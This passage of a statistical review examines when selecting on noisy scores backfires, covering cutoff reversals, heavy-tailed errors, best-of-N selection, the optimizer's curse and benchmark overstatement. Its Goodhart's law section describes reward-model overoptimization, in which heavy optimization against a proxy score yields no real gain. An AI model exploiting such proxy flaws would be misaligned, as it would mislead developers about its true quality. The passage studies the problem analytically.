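Lagziel and Lehrer also prove a version with a continuous error, since an error that is either zero or enormous may look contrived. With high probability, the error is uniformly distributed over a narrow band around zero. Otherwise, it is uniformly distributed over the values outside the band, up to the full range of capability in either direction. The two cutoffs are the maximum capability and a point just above it.

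Suppose again that the pool is spread evenly from 0 to 100, but now 99.9% of errors are within one point of zero and the rest are spread evenly between 1 and 100 points in both directions. Candidates who score at least 100 have an average capability of 96.6, while those who score at least 101 have an average of 67.0. Raising the pass mark by one point lowers average capability by almost 30 points because a score of 101 requires an error of more than one point. The average stays above the pool's average of 50 in this case because weaker candidates need larger errors to reach 101, so they are less likely to reach it.

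Lagziel and Lehrer conclude that a stricter cutoff can select worse candidates even when the test is accurate, and that the test's accuracy makes this effect worse. When nearly all scores are right, the candidates just below the highest score possible without error are very good, and a cutoff that excludes them leaves mostly candidates whose scores are too high by mistake.

### Errors that take only a few values

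Another claim covers pools in which capability and error each take finitely many values. If the gap between the lowest and highest errors is wider than the gap between any two neighbouring levels of capability, then multiplying the errors by some number between 0 and 1 produces a cutoff reversal. The proof shrinks the errors just enough that no two combinations of capability and error give the same score, then sets the cutoff at the score of a top candidate with the lowest possible error. Raising the cutoff slightly excludes only top candidates, while some weaker candidates with higher errors remain, so the average capability falls.

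In the journal example, the unluckiest top papers are A− papers that got a B. If errors are exactly two grades, raising the bar above B does no harm, because it also excludes an equal number of overrated C+ papers. If errors are 1.9 grades, these A− papers score 8.1 and the C+ papers score 7.9. Raising the bar from 8.1 to slightly higher then excludes only A− papers, and the average quality of accepted papers falls from 9.04 to 9.02.

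A reversal that small would hardly matter. It also arises because errors of 1.9 grades occur and errors of 1.8 do not. If the errors followed a normal curve of similar width, the monotone likelihood ratio property would hold and the average could never fall. The claim covers many combinations of pool and error but gives no reason to expect a large reversal in any of them.

### Where the average can fall, and how far

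Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that if no error lowers a score by more than d points, the cutoff mean cannot fall at any cutoff below μ − d. A candidate who scores less than μ − d must have a capability below μ, so raising the cutoff in this range removes only below-average candidates. In the journal example, μ is 8 and d is 2, so no reversal can occur at cutoffs below 6 (a C+).

The lemma also bounds the size of the fall. Capability is score minus error, so

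E[V | S ≥ b] = E[S | S ≥ b] − E[N | S ≥ b]

Raising the cutoff never lowers the average score of the candidates who pass, but it can raise their average error by as much as the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. Their average capability can therefore fall by at most that difference. If errors never exceed 3 points in either direction, a stricter cutoff can lower average capability by at most 6 points. The actual fall is often smaller than this limit. In the journal example, the limit is four grades and the actual fall is half a grade.

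The proof of the lemma relies on another fact, which holds for any independent additive error, however large. The average capability of those who pass a cutoff is never below the plain average of the pool. To see why, write p(v) for the probability that a candidate of capability v passes:

p(v) = P(N ≥ b − v)

A more capable candidate needs a smaller error to pass, so p(v) never falls as v rises. The average among those who pass weights each candidate by p(v), and a short calculation gives

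E[V | S ≥ b] − μ = Cov(V, p(V)) / E[p(V)]

The covariance of a variable with a nondecreasing function of itself cannot be negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. The same reasoning applies to choosing the top scorer among K candidates, because a more capable candidate is at least as likely to win as a less capable one.

When errors are independent of capability, a stricter cutoff can therefore eliminate all the benefit of testing, but it can't make the expected capability of the selected candidates worse than that of a random draw from the pool. The fall in expected capability can't exceed M − μ, the gap between the best capability and the average. Lagziel and Lehrer's theorem shows that the fall can get arbitrarily close to this limit.

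The floor applies only to cutoffs. Expected capability at one exact score can be lower than the pool's average. With the faulty grader described earlier, for example, a score of 90 belonged to the weakest candidate in the pool. The floor also requires that weak candidates be no more likely to pass than strong ones. If the leak in the benchmark example had reached only weak candidates, everyone above 90 would have a true rate of 40%, and the developer would do better picking at random.

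### Reversals of the whole distribution

For exact scores, the 2011 theorem of Chambers and Healy shows that, with the right error, candidates at a lower score first-order stochastically dominate those at a higher one, meaning that they have at least as good a chance of exceeding any level of capability. The lower average at the higher score therefore need not come from a few very bad candidates among mostly better ones.

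In a later paper, Chambers and Healy note that a reversal can occur even when the error is symmetric around zero with a single peak, so that small errors are more common than large ones. They also point out that in a reversal the higher score is worse news, whereas a failure of the MLRP may mean only that neither score is clearly better news.

Heinsalu's note, which joined this result to Lagziel and Lehrer's, contains an error distribution that shows how such a reversal works. With capability again between 0 and 1, the error e has the density

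f(e) = 1 − ⅔e for e between 0 and 1

f(e) = ⅓ for e between 1 and 2

The density slopes down from 1 to ⅓, stays flat, and then drops to zero. Heinsalu describes it as a triangle joined to a rectangle.

A candidate of capability v scores exactly 1 when its error is 1 − v, which lies on the sloping part of the error density, where the density is ⅓ + ⅔v. A candidate with a capability of 1 is therefore three times as likely to get this score as one with a capability of 0, so a score of 1 is evidence of higher capability. A score of 2 requires an error of 2 − v, which lies on the flat part. Every capability is equally likely to produce that score, so the candidates that get it are a random sample of the pool. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected capability is 0.583 for a score of 1 and 0.5 for a score of 2.

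These errors are never negative, but the two posterior means don't depend on that, because only positive errors can produce scores of 1 or 2. If we mirror the density onto the negative side and halve the height of both sides, the error distribution becomes symmetric with a single peak, and both posterior means stay the same.

### From exact scores to cutoffs

Heinsalu extends this reversal from exact scores to cutoffs by constructing the second test mentioned earlier. The probability of passing a cutoff z on that test equals the density of scoring exactly z on the original test. Passing the cutoff therefore gives the same information about capability as scoring exactly z on the original test, because by Bayes' theorem a result affects the posterior only through how its likelihood varies with capability.

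For this to work, f(e) must be a valid probability that an error is e or more, so it must start at 1, never rise, and end at zero. The triangle and rectangle meet these conditions. The probability falls linearly from 1 to ⅓ as e goes from 0 to 1, so two-thirds of errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It stays at ⅓ until e reaches 2 and then drops to zero, so the remaining third of errors are exactly 2.

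On the second test, two candidates in three get a random bonus of up to the full range of capability, and one in three gets a bonus of twice that range. A cutoff of 2 admits only candidates with the large bonus, who are a random sample of the pool. A cutoff of 1 also admits some candidates with smaller bonuses, who needed some capability to reach it. The mechanism is the same as in Lagziel and Lehrer's proof, but here the large error is common.

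Heinsalu's theorem strengthens Lagziel and Lehrer's in two ways. The lower cutoff gives a better distribution of capability overall, not only a better average. And a single error distribution makes the lower cutoff better for every pool whose capabilities span the same range, whereas Lagziel and Lehrer choose the error to suit the pool. Their own error also has both properties if δ is fixed, because the higher cutoff still admits a random sample and the lower one still favours capable candidates, however capability is distributed between 0 and 1. They need to adapt δ to the pool only to bring the average at the lower cutoff close to the maximum.

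Heinsalu's error has an average above zero, which does no harm because anyone who knows the average can subtract it. Its drawback is that it remains lopsided after the subtraction, while Lagziel and Lehrer's error is symmetric. A further corollary removes the lump of errors at exactly 2. Heinsalu also tilts the flat part of the density slightly and replaces its sudden drop to zero with a steep slope, and the lower cutoff still gives the better distribution.

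Heinsalu shows that such complete reversals, where a lower score dominates a higher one, are impossible if capability can take any value in a range and the errors span no more than that range. Suppose capabilities run from 0 to 100 and errors never exceed 10 points. A score of 85 rules out a capability above 95, but a score of 90 does not. Candidates who score 90 therefore have the better chance of exceeding 95, so the lower score cannot dominate. Average capability can still be lower at the higher score, because a few candidates scattered thinly across the range are enough to prevent dominance but hardly affect the average.

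### What the theorems leave open

For every bounded pool, some error causes a reversal, but not every error does. The fact that capability is bounded is therefore no evidence that a reversal will occur. In a blog post about their paper, Lehrer and Lagziel describe the work as purely theoretical and hope that data will follow. They expect reversals mainly in highly selective settings, where so few candidates pass that a few mistakes can change the average.

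In an online appendix, Lagziel and Lehrer prove that every pool with unbounded capability and a finite average also has a cutoff reversal under some error. They let the error be 0, n or −n, each with a probability of one third, and make n very large. Suppose n is 1,000 in the normal pool with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A cutoff of 50 admits everyone with the positive error and the better half of those with no error, and their average is 52.7. A cutoff of 150 admits almost only those with the positive error, and the average falls to 50. Bounded capability is needed for the stronger conclusion that the average can fall from near the maximum, because an unbounded pool has no maximum.

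An error of 1,000 points is unrealistic on a benchmark, and pass rates tightly limit even the errors in the main theorem. Lagziel and Lehrer's large error must lift the weakest candidate past the strongest, so it must be bigger than the range of capability in the pool. Since the error is symmetric, the possible scores span more than three times that range, and they fit between 0 and 100% only if the pool's capabilities span less than about 33 percentage points. Chang and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints in a typical training run, and a pool with that range is well within the limit. If the pool contains both models that can pass nothing and models that can pass everything, no error can be independent of capability. Leaks and grading faults don't have this limit, because they can push every affected model towards the same high score.

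### Changing the amount of noise

Whether a less accurate test can select better candidates depends on what the developer holds fixed. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows this by multiplying every candidate's error by the same factor and comparing the groups selected before and after. If the developer always takes the same share of candidates, such as the top 5%, larger errors never improve the group. The candidates selected with smaller errors dominate those selected with larger ones, even if errors depend on capability.

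In the journal example, the top 5% of papers have an average quality of 9.2 when errors are two grades. If the errors shrink to one grade and the editor breaks ties at random, the average rises to 9.73. With no errors, it is 10. A test with a reversal is therefore still worth improving. If a developer selects a fixed number of candidates, shrinking all the test's errors by the same proportion cannot lower the average quality of those selected.

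With a fixed pass mark, more noise can raise the average capability of those who pass, because the number who pass also changes. Lu and Smits find that, when capability and error are independent and normal, this happens only if the pass mark would admit more than about 80% of candidates without noise, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the best few. A pass mark that low is well below the pool's average, so noise pushes out more candidates than it lets in. Many of those it pushes out are only just good enough to pass, so losing them raises the average.

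Selecting repeatedly on the same score has an effect like making the cutoff stricter each time. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. On average, half were highly skilled at the start. In each period, new firms replaced the 10% with the lowest performance. Performance was skill plus luck, and each firm kept the luck it started with. When extreme luck was very frequent, the share of highly skilled firms rose at first, then fell back towards one half. The share kept rising when every firm instead got new luck in each period, because one extreme draw could no longer keep a firm in business. It also kept rising when firms kept their luck but the luck was normally distributed.

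## Why the tail of the error distribution decides the outcome

Lagziel and Lehrer tailored their error distribution to each pool, so their result doesn't settle what happens under the distributions statisticians commonly use. With those, the outcome at very high pass marks depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is heavy-tailed, as in the Cauchy or Student-t distribution, they become rare so slowly that a high enough pass mark removes nearly all the benefit of testing. Under light-tailed error, such as the normal, large errors become rare quickly enough that a higher score is always better evidence of capability.

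### Three limits

Suppose that capability is bounded, that the error is independent of it, and that errors have no largest possible size. The cutoff mean at b weights a candidate of capability v by its chance of passing, P(N ≥ b − v). Dividing every weight by P(N ≥ b) leaves the average unchanged and gives

E[V | S ≥ b] = E[V · w(V)] / E[w(V)], where w(v) = P(N ≥ b − v) / P(N ≥ b)

The weight w(v) is the chance that a candidate with capability v passes, divided by the chance for a candidate with zero capability. The limit of the cutoff mean depends on how these weights change as b rises.

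If w(v) tends to 1 for every v, all candidates become equally likely to pass, and the cutoff mean returns to μ, the average of the pool. Statisticians call such errors long-tailed. For example, if P(N ≥ x) falls in proportion to 1/x², a candidate with a capability of 10 is 1.23 times as likely as one with zero capability to pass a cutoff of 100, but only 1.02 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 1,000.

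If P(N ≥ x) falls like e^(−λx), an exponential tail, then w(v) settles at e^(λv). The cutoff mean settles at a reweighted average,

m(λ) = E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

which lies above μ but below M, the highest capability in the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this plateau for capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and exponential errors that are never negative. In that case m(λ) equals e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ. If the errors average 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90. If they average 1, it is at 0.58.

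If the error is normal with standard deviation σ, a candidate with capability v₂ is more likely to pass than one with a lower capability v₁, by a factor that grows roughly like e^(b(v₂ − v₁)/σ²) as the cutoff b rises. This factor grows without limit, so the best candidates eventually make up nearly all of those that pass, and the cutoff mean approaches M.

The first case guarantees a cutoff reversal. With independent error, the cutoff mean is never below μ, and it equals μ only if every capability level in the pool has the same chance of passing. That cannot be true at every cutoff unless all candidates are equally capable. Otherwise, the probability of an error of at least x would return to the same value at regular intervals as x rose, but it must fall from 1 to 0. So the cutoff mean is above μ at some cutoff, and it must fall because it later returns to μ. This holds for every bounded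 pool and every long-tailed error, but we cannot tell from this argument where the fall begins or how large it is.

### An example with Cauchy error

Suppose half the candidates can do a certain job (V = 1) and half cannot (V = 0). The test adds Cauchy error with a scale of 0.5. The Cauchy distribution is symmetric with a single peak, and half its values lie within one scale unit of the center, but its tails are so thick that it has no mean or variance. The probability of a large error is

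P(N ≥ x) = ½ − arctan(2x) / π

A capable candidate reaches a cutoff of 2 if its error is at least 1, which has a probability of 0.148. An incapable one reaches it if its error is at least 2, which has a probability of 0.078. The cutoff mean is therefore 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.078), or about 0.65. The table compares this test with two others whose middle half of errors also lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

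| Cutoff | Cauchy error | Double-exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | above 0.9999 |

The tests are equally good at a cutoff of 0.5. Under Cauchy error, the cutoff mean peaks at about 0.78 when the cutoff is near 0.85, then falls towards 0.5 as the cutoff rises further.

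The tests also differ in how often candidates pass the higher cutoffs. With Cauchy error, 3.6% of the pool scores 5 or more, compared with about one candidate in 59 million with normal error. A score of 5 would give near-certainty if the errors were normal, but a developer will almost never see one in that case. If a candidate does score 5, the most likely explanation is that the errors are not normal.

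### Reversals at exact scores

In the Cauchy example, the posterior mean peaks at 0.85 for a score of about 1.2, then falls to 0.77 at a score of 2, 0.61 at 5 and 0.55 at 10.

Heinsalu proved that such a fall affects the whole distribution of capability. Write f(s | v) for the density of the score s among candidates of capability v. Theorem 6 of the note assumes that capability has an upper bound and that

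d/ds log f(s | v) decreases as v rises

Under this condition, raising the score makes it less plausible that a capable candidate produced it. This is the opposite of Milgrom's monotone likelihood ratio property. By the theorem, a slightly higher score never raises the chance that the candidate exceeds any given level of capability. If the decrease in plausibility is strict, the higher score lowers that chance for every level inside the pool's range. The theorem holds even if the error depends on capability.

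Corollary 8 covers independent errors. Let f be the density of the error, and suppose f′/f increases for all errors above some point ε*. Then, for any two scores above M + ε*, candidates with the lower score are at least as likely as those with the higher score to exceed any level of capability. Under the Cauchy error above, f′/f increases above 0.5, so the reversal holds between any two scores above 1.5. Exponential error is the borderline case because its f′/f is constant. The earlier theorems of Chambers and Healy and of Lagziel and Lehrer construct a reversal at two chosen points, whereas Corollary 8 applies to every pair of high scores.

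Heinsalu also points to a reversal in real tax records, where the score is the wealth people declare and the error is the wealth they hide. In figures published by Alstadsæter and co-authors in 2019, the tenth of people who declared the least had more total wealth than the next tenth. Low declarations were also associated with more frequent and larger evasion. However, evasion depends on wealth, so the error is not independent of the quantity the score measures.

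### How many candidates to try

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze best-of-N selection from K candidates. Let Q(u) be the expected capability of a candidate whose score is higher than a fraction u of all scores. The expected capability of the winner is

W(K) = ∫ Q(u) K uᴷ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The winner's expected capability, W, is a weighted average of Q, the expected capability at each score. With K candidates, most of the weight falls on roughly the top 1/K of scores. Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that adding candidates can lower W only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that a higher score implies lower expected capability. If Q has a single peak, so does W, and a developer who could measure W would lose nothing by stopping at its first decline. If Q returns to the average capability, μ, at the very top scores, and some number of candidates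 beats a random choice, then some finite number of candidates is best.

They also calculate how fast W(K) approaches its limit. The formulas assume that V is bounded, N is independent of V, and the error density is positive everywhere.

For heavy-tailed error whose density falls like x^(−(ν+1)), with a smoothly declining slope,

W(K) − μ ≈ (ν + 1) Γ(1 + 1/ν) Var(V) / s_K

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and s_K is the size that an error exceeds with probability 1/K. Apart from slowly changing factors, s_K grows like K^(1/ν).

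For an error density that is exactly exponential beyond a point t₀,

|W(K) − m(λ)| ≤ (M − L) · F(t₀ + M)ᴷ

where L is the lowest capability in the pool and F(x) is the share of scores at or below x.

For normal error and a capability of either 0 or 1,

1 − W(K) = exp(−(1 + o(1)) √(2 ln K) / σ)

where o(1) is a term that vanishes as K grows. For normal error and a capability whose density near the maximum is proportional to (M − v)^β,

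M − W(K) ≈ (β + 1) σ / √(2 ln K)

In the Cauchy example, ν is 1 and the first formula reduces to π/K. The winner's expected capability is highest with five candidates, at 0.72, and falls to about 0.53 with a hundred and 0.503 with a thousand. Under the normal error in the table, it is about 0.98 with a hundred candidates. Under the double-exponential error, it is within 0.001 of its plateau of 0.80 with only twenty.

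When error is normal and capability varies continuously, adding more candidates improves the winner only slowly. If capabilities are evenly spread (β = 0), halving the winner's remaining distance from the maximum capability requires raising the number of candidates to the fourth power, for example from a hundred to a hundred million.

Gui and colleagues also found the best number of candidates when errors follow a Student-t distribution, whose tails get thinner as a parameter called the degrees of freedom rises. One degree of freedom gives the Cauchy distribution. When capability was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the error scale was 1 or 3, the best number was 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the scale barely changed these numbers because errors at both scales were large compared with the gap in capability. The best number is higher when the test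 is more accurate.

A heavy tail can be harmless in practice if the decline begins only at a large enough number of candidates. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 candidates with evenly spread capabilities. Errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom caused a decline at all six noise levels they tested. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom caused none, although the theorem guarantees a decline with enough candidates. The results differ because the winner's advantage over a random choice shrinks like K^(−1/ν), where K is the number of candidates and ν is the degrees of freedom. At 512 candidates, this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30.

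### Rare errors with heavy tails

Suppose nearly all errors are normally distributed, but a small fraction η come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Above some score, nearly every candidate has a heavy-tailed error, and expected capability returns to μ. Gui and colleagues proved that this happens however small η is. They also showed that such errors can change the winner's expected capability by at most (M − L)Kη. If one score in 100,000 has a heavy-tailed error and a developer compares 100 candidates, the effect is at most a thousandth of the pool's capability range.

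An experiment with a limited number of candidates therefore cannot prove that expected capability will never decline. For the same reason, a fault that affects one score in a million is unlikely to affect a developer's choice among 20 checkpoints.

### Goodhart's law

Researchers in AI alignment study the same question under the name of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, drop the assumption that capability is bounded. They prove that E[V | S ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t rises if V and N are independent and three conditions hold:

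- V has a finite mean.
- N is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level, because one huge error usually accounts for a huge sum.
- The tail of V is sufficiently thinner than that of N, in the sense that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(N > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

The proof considers three ways a candidate could reach an enormous score: ordinary capability with an enormous error, enormous capability with an ordinary error, or a large amount of both. A large amount of both is rare because one enormous error is likelier than two merely large contributions. Enormous capability is rare because capability has the thinner tail. Almost every candidate that passes therefore does so because of an enormous error, and its capability is typical of the pool. In a bounded pool, capability has no tail, so the third condition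 holds automatically.

Their condition for success is that P(N > t + 1) / P(N > t) tends to 0 as t grows, which holds for normal error. If V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, expected capability grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Exponential error meets neither this condition nor the second condition for failure.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates both results for reward models, which are models trained to score a language model's answers. "Catastrophic" here means that selecting heavily on the score does no better than not selecting at all.

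El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead track the correlation between score and capability among the top fraction α of scores. They call it weak Goodhart's law when this correlation approaches zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong Goodhart's law when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. The correlation can be negative only if there is a score reversal, meaning that expected capability falls somewhere as the score rises. A correlation near zero can occur without a reversal. Under normal distributions, for example, the correlation falls very slowly towards zero as α shrinks, while expected capability keeps rising with the score.

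When capabilities are evenly spread and the error density is proportional to x^(−β), with β above 3, the correlation between score and capability becomes negative among the models that pass the cutoff. El-Mhamdi and Hoang trace this to a property of power laws. An error that exceeds a level x does so by x/(β − 2) on average, so the average excess grows with x. A weaker model needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, so it tends to pass by a wider margin. The highest scores among the models that pass therefore tend to belong to the weaker ones.

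If error and capability both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail determines how score and capability correlate among the top scorers. The correlation approaches 1 if capability has the heavier tail and becomes negative if error does, though the negative correlation may appear only under extreme selection. In one example, it appeared only when selecting about the top one in four million.

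El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law results that the selected fraction of the pool should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and capability across the whole pool. This minimum is nearly half the pool for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious if errors are normally distributed, because expected capability then keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

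For log-normal error they had only numerical results, in which expected capability rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Log-normal error is long-tailed, so even if the second rise is real, expected capability must eventually fall back to the average.

### Errors that depend on capability

Independence protects the developer in one respect, because it keeps the cutoff mean from falling below μ. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases without it. In the first, capability and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For large cutoffs t,

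E[V | S > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

when capability and error both average zero. They assume that a is greater than b, which makes a + c positive, so expected capability grows with the cutoff even though its correlation with the score among those who pass tends to zero. They call this combination benign.

If the error is not independent of capability, a higher score can imply lower expected capability even when both are normally distributed, provided the test penalizes more capable models heavily enough. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 10, the error has one of 20, and their correlation is −0.6. The slope of expected capability against score is then −20/260, so expected capability falls by one point for every 13-point increase in score, at all scores.

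In the second case, capability is exponentially distributed and large errors occur mainly among the least capable candidates. As the cutoff rises, expected capability falls to zero, its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for a fall to the minimum, which is narrower than the earlier paper's use. In their model, a thinner error tail makes the fall faster, because a given large error then requires an even weaker candidate. This result depends on the link they assumed between capability and error, so it does not mean that thin tails are dangerous in general.

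Normal errors can also cause a reversal if their size depends on capability, as in the earlier example of weak candidates with noisy scores. Gui and colleagues show that if the error's standard deviation varies continuously with capability and is largest at a single level, expected capability converges to that level as the score rises without limit. If the weakest candidates have the noisiest scores, the top scorer in a large enough pool will therefore be one of the weakest. In one of their simulations, choosing the top scorer from 512 candidates was already worse than choosing at random.

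Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a test measures exceptional candidates perfectly. Capability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test adds normal error with a variance of 4 to the scores of candidates with capability between −1 and 1, and measures everyone else exactly. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because a large error there is far more common than an equally large true capability. Kwa and colleagues say expected capability approaches 0 as the score rises, but it approaches 1, because with normal error the highest scores in the middle group come mostly from candidates with capability near 1. If the test added the same normal error to everyone's score, expected capability would grow without limit.

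El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected capability falls without limit as the cutoff score rises. In their construction, capability has no lower bound, and the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of capability, but its tail is thicker for worse candidates. Someone who checked that the test was unbiased and equally precise at every level would not find the problem.

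### The dispute over the prior

The results for heavy-tailed error assume that capability is bounded or has a thinner tail than the error. If capability also has a heavy tail, extraordinary candidates are less rare, and an extraordinary score is more credible. The table gives the expected capability for three scores, with capability and error either normal or Cauchy. Capability is centered on 50 and error on zero, and each has a standard deviation (if normal) or a scale (if Cauchy) of 10.

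| Capability | Error | Score of 70 | Score of 90 | Score of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 57.2 | 55.6 | 52.0 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 62.8 | 84.4 | 148.0 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 60 | 70 | 100 |

Only the second row has a reversal. Its prior is thin-tailed but unbounded, so a reversal doesn't require a bounded prior. In the third row, higher scores overstate capability by less. The last row has the same averages as the first, but a candidate that scores 150 probably has a capability near 50 or near 150, with even odds, and is unlikely to be near 100.

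Bayesian statisticians treat this as a conflict between the prior and the data. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi) reviews proofs that, as the two move apart, a heavy-tailed model eventually rejects one of them completely. The proofs cover cases that include a single observation of a single unknown quantity, which is what a developer with one score has. In *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, Andrade and Omey (2012) choose heavy-tailed distributions so that the conflict resolves in favor of the source they find more credible. A developer who assumes thin-tailed capability and heavy-tailed error has therefore decided in advance to disbelieve extreme scores, which are too rare to provide much of a check on that decision.

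A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so if the questions are independent, the error due to luck is close to normal and therefore light-tailed. Errors from leaked answers and broken graders do not average out in this way and can make the tail heavier. Unequal precision also thickens the tail, because normal errors whose variance differs between candidates can follow a Student-t distribution across the pool.

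Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The test covered total scores, so it gives only indirect evidence about errors, and samples of this size provide little evidence about rarer errors. They also doubt that the errors are independent of quality. They suggest that dependence between the two explains why earlier researchers found that quality falls when a system optimizes hard for a reward model's score, even though the tails appear light.

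Whether a thin-tailed prior is reasonable depends on what the score measures. Some quantities, such as a trading agent's profit, have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed and that capping the agent's reward would remove its incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Treating a very large profit as an error merely because it is large could be just as costly.

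Even under a bounded prior, such as one over pass rates, a very high score can come from either a breakthrough or a measurement fault, so the developer has to estimate how common each is. Suppose ordinary candidates have true pass rates spread evenly between 60% and 70%, and the test usually measures them exactly. A few candidates are breakthroughs with a true rate of 95%, and a few ordinary candidates score 95% because of a fault. A score of 70% implies a true rate of 70%. A score of 95% implies an expected true rate of (65 + 30p)%, where p is the share of such scores that come from breakthroughs. The higher score therefore implies lower expected capability only if p is below one sixth, which means that faults produce scores of 95% more than five times as often as breakthroughs do.

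### Heavy tails on a scale from 0 to 100%

A distribution on a bounded scale cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and a pass mark on that scale cannot rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a bounded error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A reversal matters for a benchmark only if it occurs among scores that candidates can get.

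A version of Heinsalu's corollary applies here. If errors span a wider range than capability, the reversal covers scores from M + ε* up to the lowest capability plus the largest error. Suppose half the candidates have a true pass rate of 60% and half have 70%, and errors follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2 points, cut off at ±25 points. Expected capability falls from 69.5 at a score of 72 to 67.3 at a score of 85. Above 85, it jumps to 70, because the weaker candidates can score at most 85. The mean capability of candidates above a cutoff falls from 69.3 at a cutoff of 68 to 68.4 at 77, then recovers. A cutoff just above 85 admits only strong candidates, but it admits less than 1% of the pool.

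Here the bound limits both the size of the reversal and the range of scores over which it occurs. The recovery depends on the largest possible error being the same for every model. If a leak instead lifts all affected models to about 95%, weaker models can also reach the top scores, and the recovery may not happen.

Results about limits at infinity can mislead when scores are bounded. On a 100-question test, the chance error in a score has a standard deviation of 5 points for a model with a true pass rate of 50% and 3 points for one with a true pass rate of 90%. If this error were exactly normal, the result about the noisiest candidates would imply that a high enough score is more likely to have come from the 50% model. But this would happen only at scores above about 150%, well above the maximum of 100%. Real scores follow a binomial distribution, under which more correct answers always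 imply higher expected capability.

A developer could also convert pass rates into an unbounded index, such as the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). This preserves the order of the scores, so the same candidate wins. It also cannot remove the full reversals that Heinsalu describes, in which the candidate with the lower score is more likely to exceed any given level of capability. Gui and colleagues show that if a reversal is impossible on one scale because the errors are independent and log-concave, it is impossible for every increasing function of capability.

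When only the average reverses, the reversal can depend on the scale used to measure capability. In the example with breakthroughs, suppose faults are eight times as common as breakthroughs, so p is one ninth. A score of 95 then implies an expected pass rate of 68.3%, while a score of 70 implies 70%. But a developer to whom a 95% model is worth ten times as much as a 70% model should still choose the candidate that scored 95.

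## How much winning benchmark scores overstate capability

Luck in the draw of questions makes the winning score too high on average, though it does not normally make a higher score imply lower expected capability. Researchers can estimate the overstatement from a leaderboard's task-by-task results. In the largest such study, it ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 4 percentage points across 14 benchmarks.

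### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The paper is about decision analysis, in which a firm might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and then choose the one that looks best.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let S₁ and V₁ be the score and capability of the winner, and S* and V* those of the candidate that is truly the most capable. Then

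S₁ − V₁ ≥ S₁ − V* ≥ S* − V*

The first inequality holds because no candidate is more capable than the best one, and the second because no candidate scores higher than the winner. The best candidate's score is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its capability, so this overstatement averages zero or more. It averages zero only if the best candidate always gets the top score.

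The proof holds without a prior and without assuming that errors are normal or independent. Calculating the size of the overstatement requires more assumptions. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler's paper, all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

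If the options differ in true value, the overstatement is smaller. The next table shows this for three options with equally spaced true values. Both the gap and the overstatement are in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
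| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in a published correction. In the corrected figures, the overstatement shrinks much more slowly as the gap between options grows. With a gap of 1, a developer would choose the best candidate nearly three times out of four and still report a score that is too high by half a standard deviation on average.

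### More candidates and more questions

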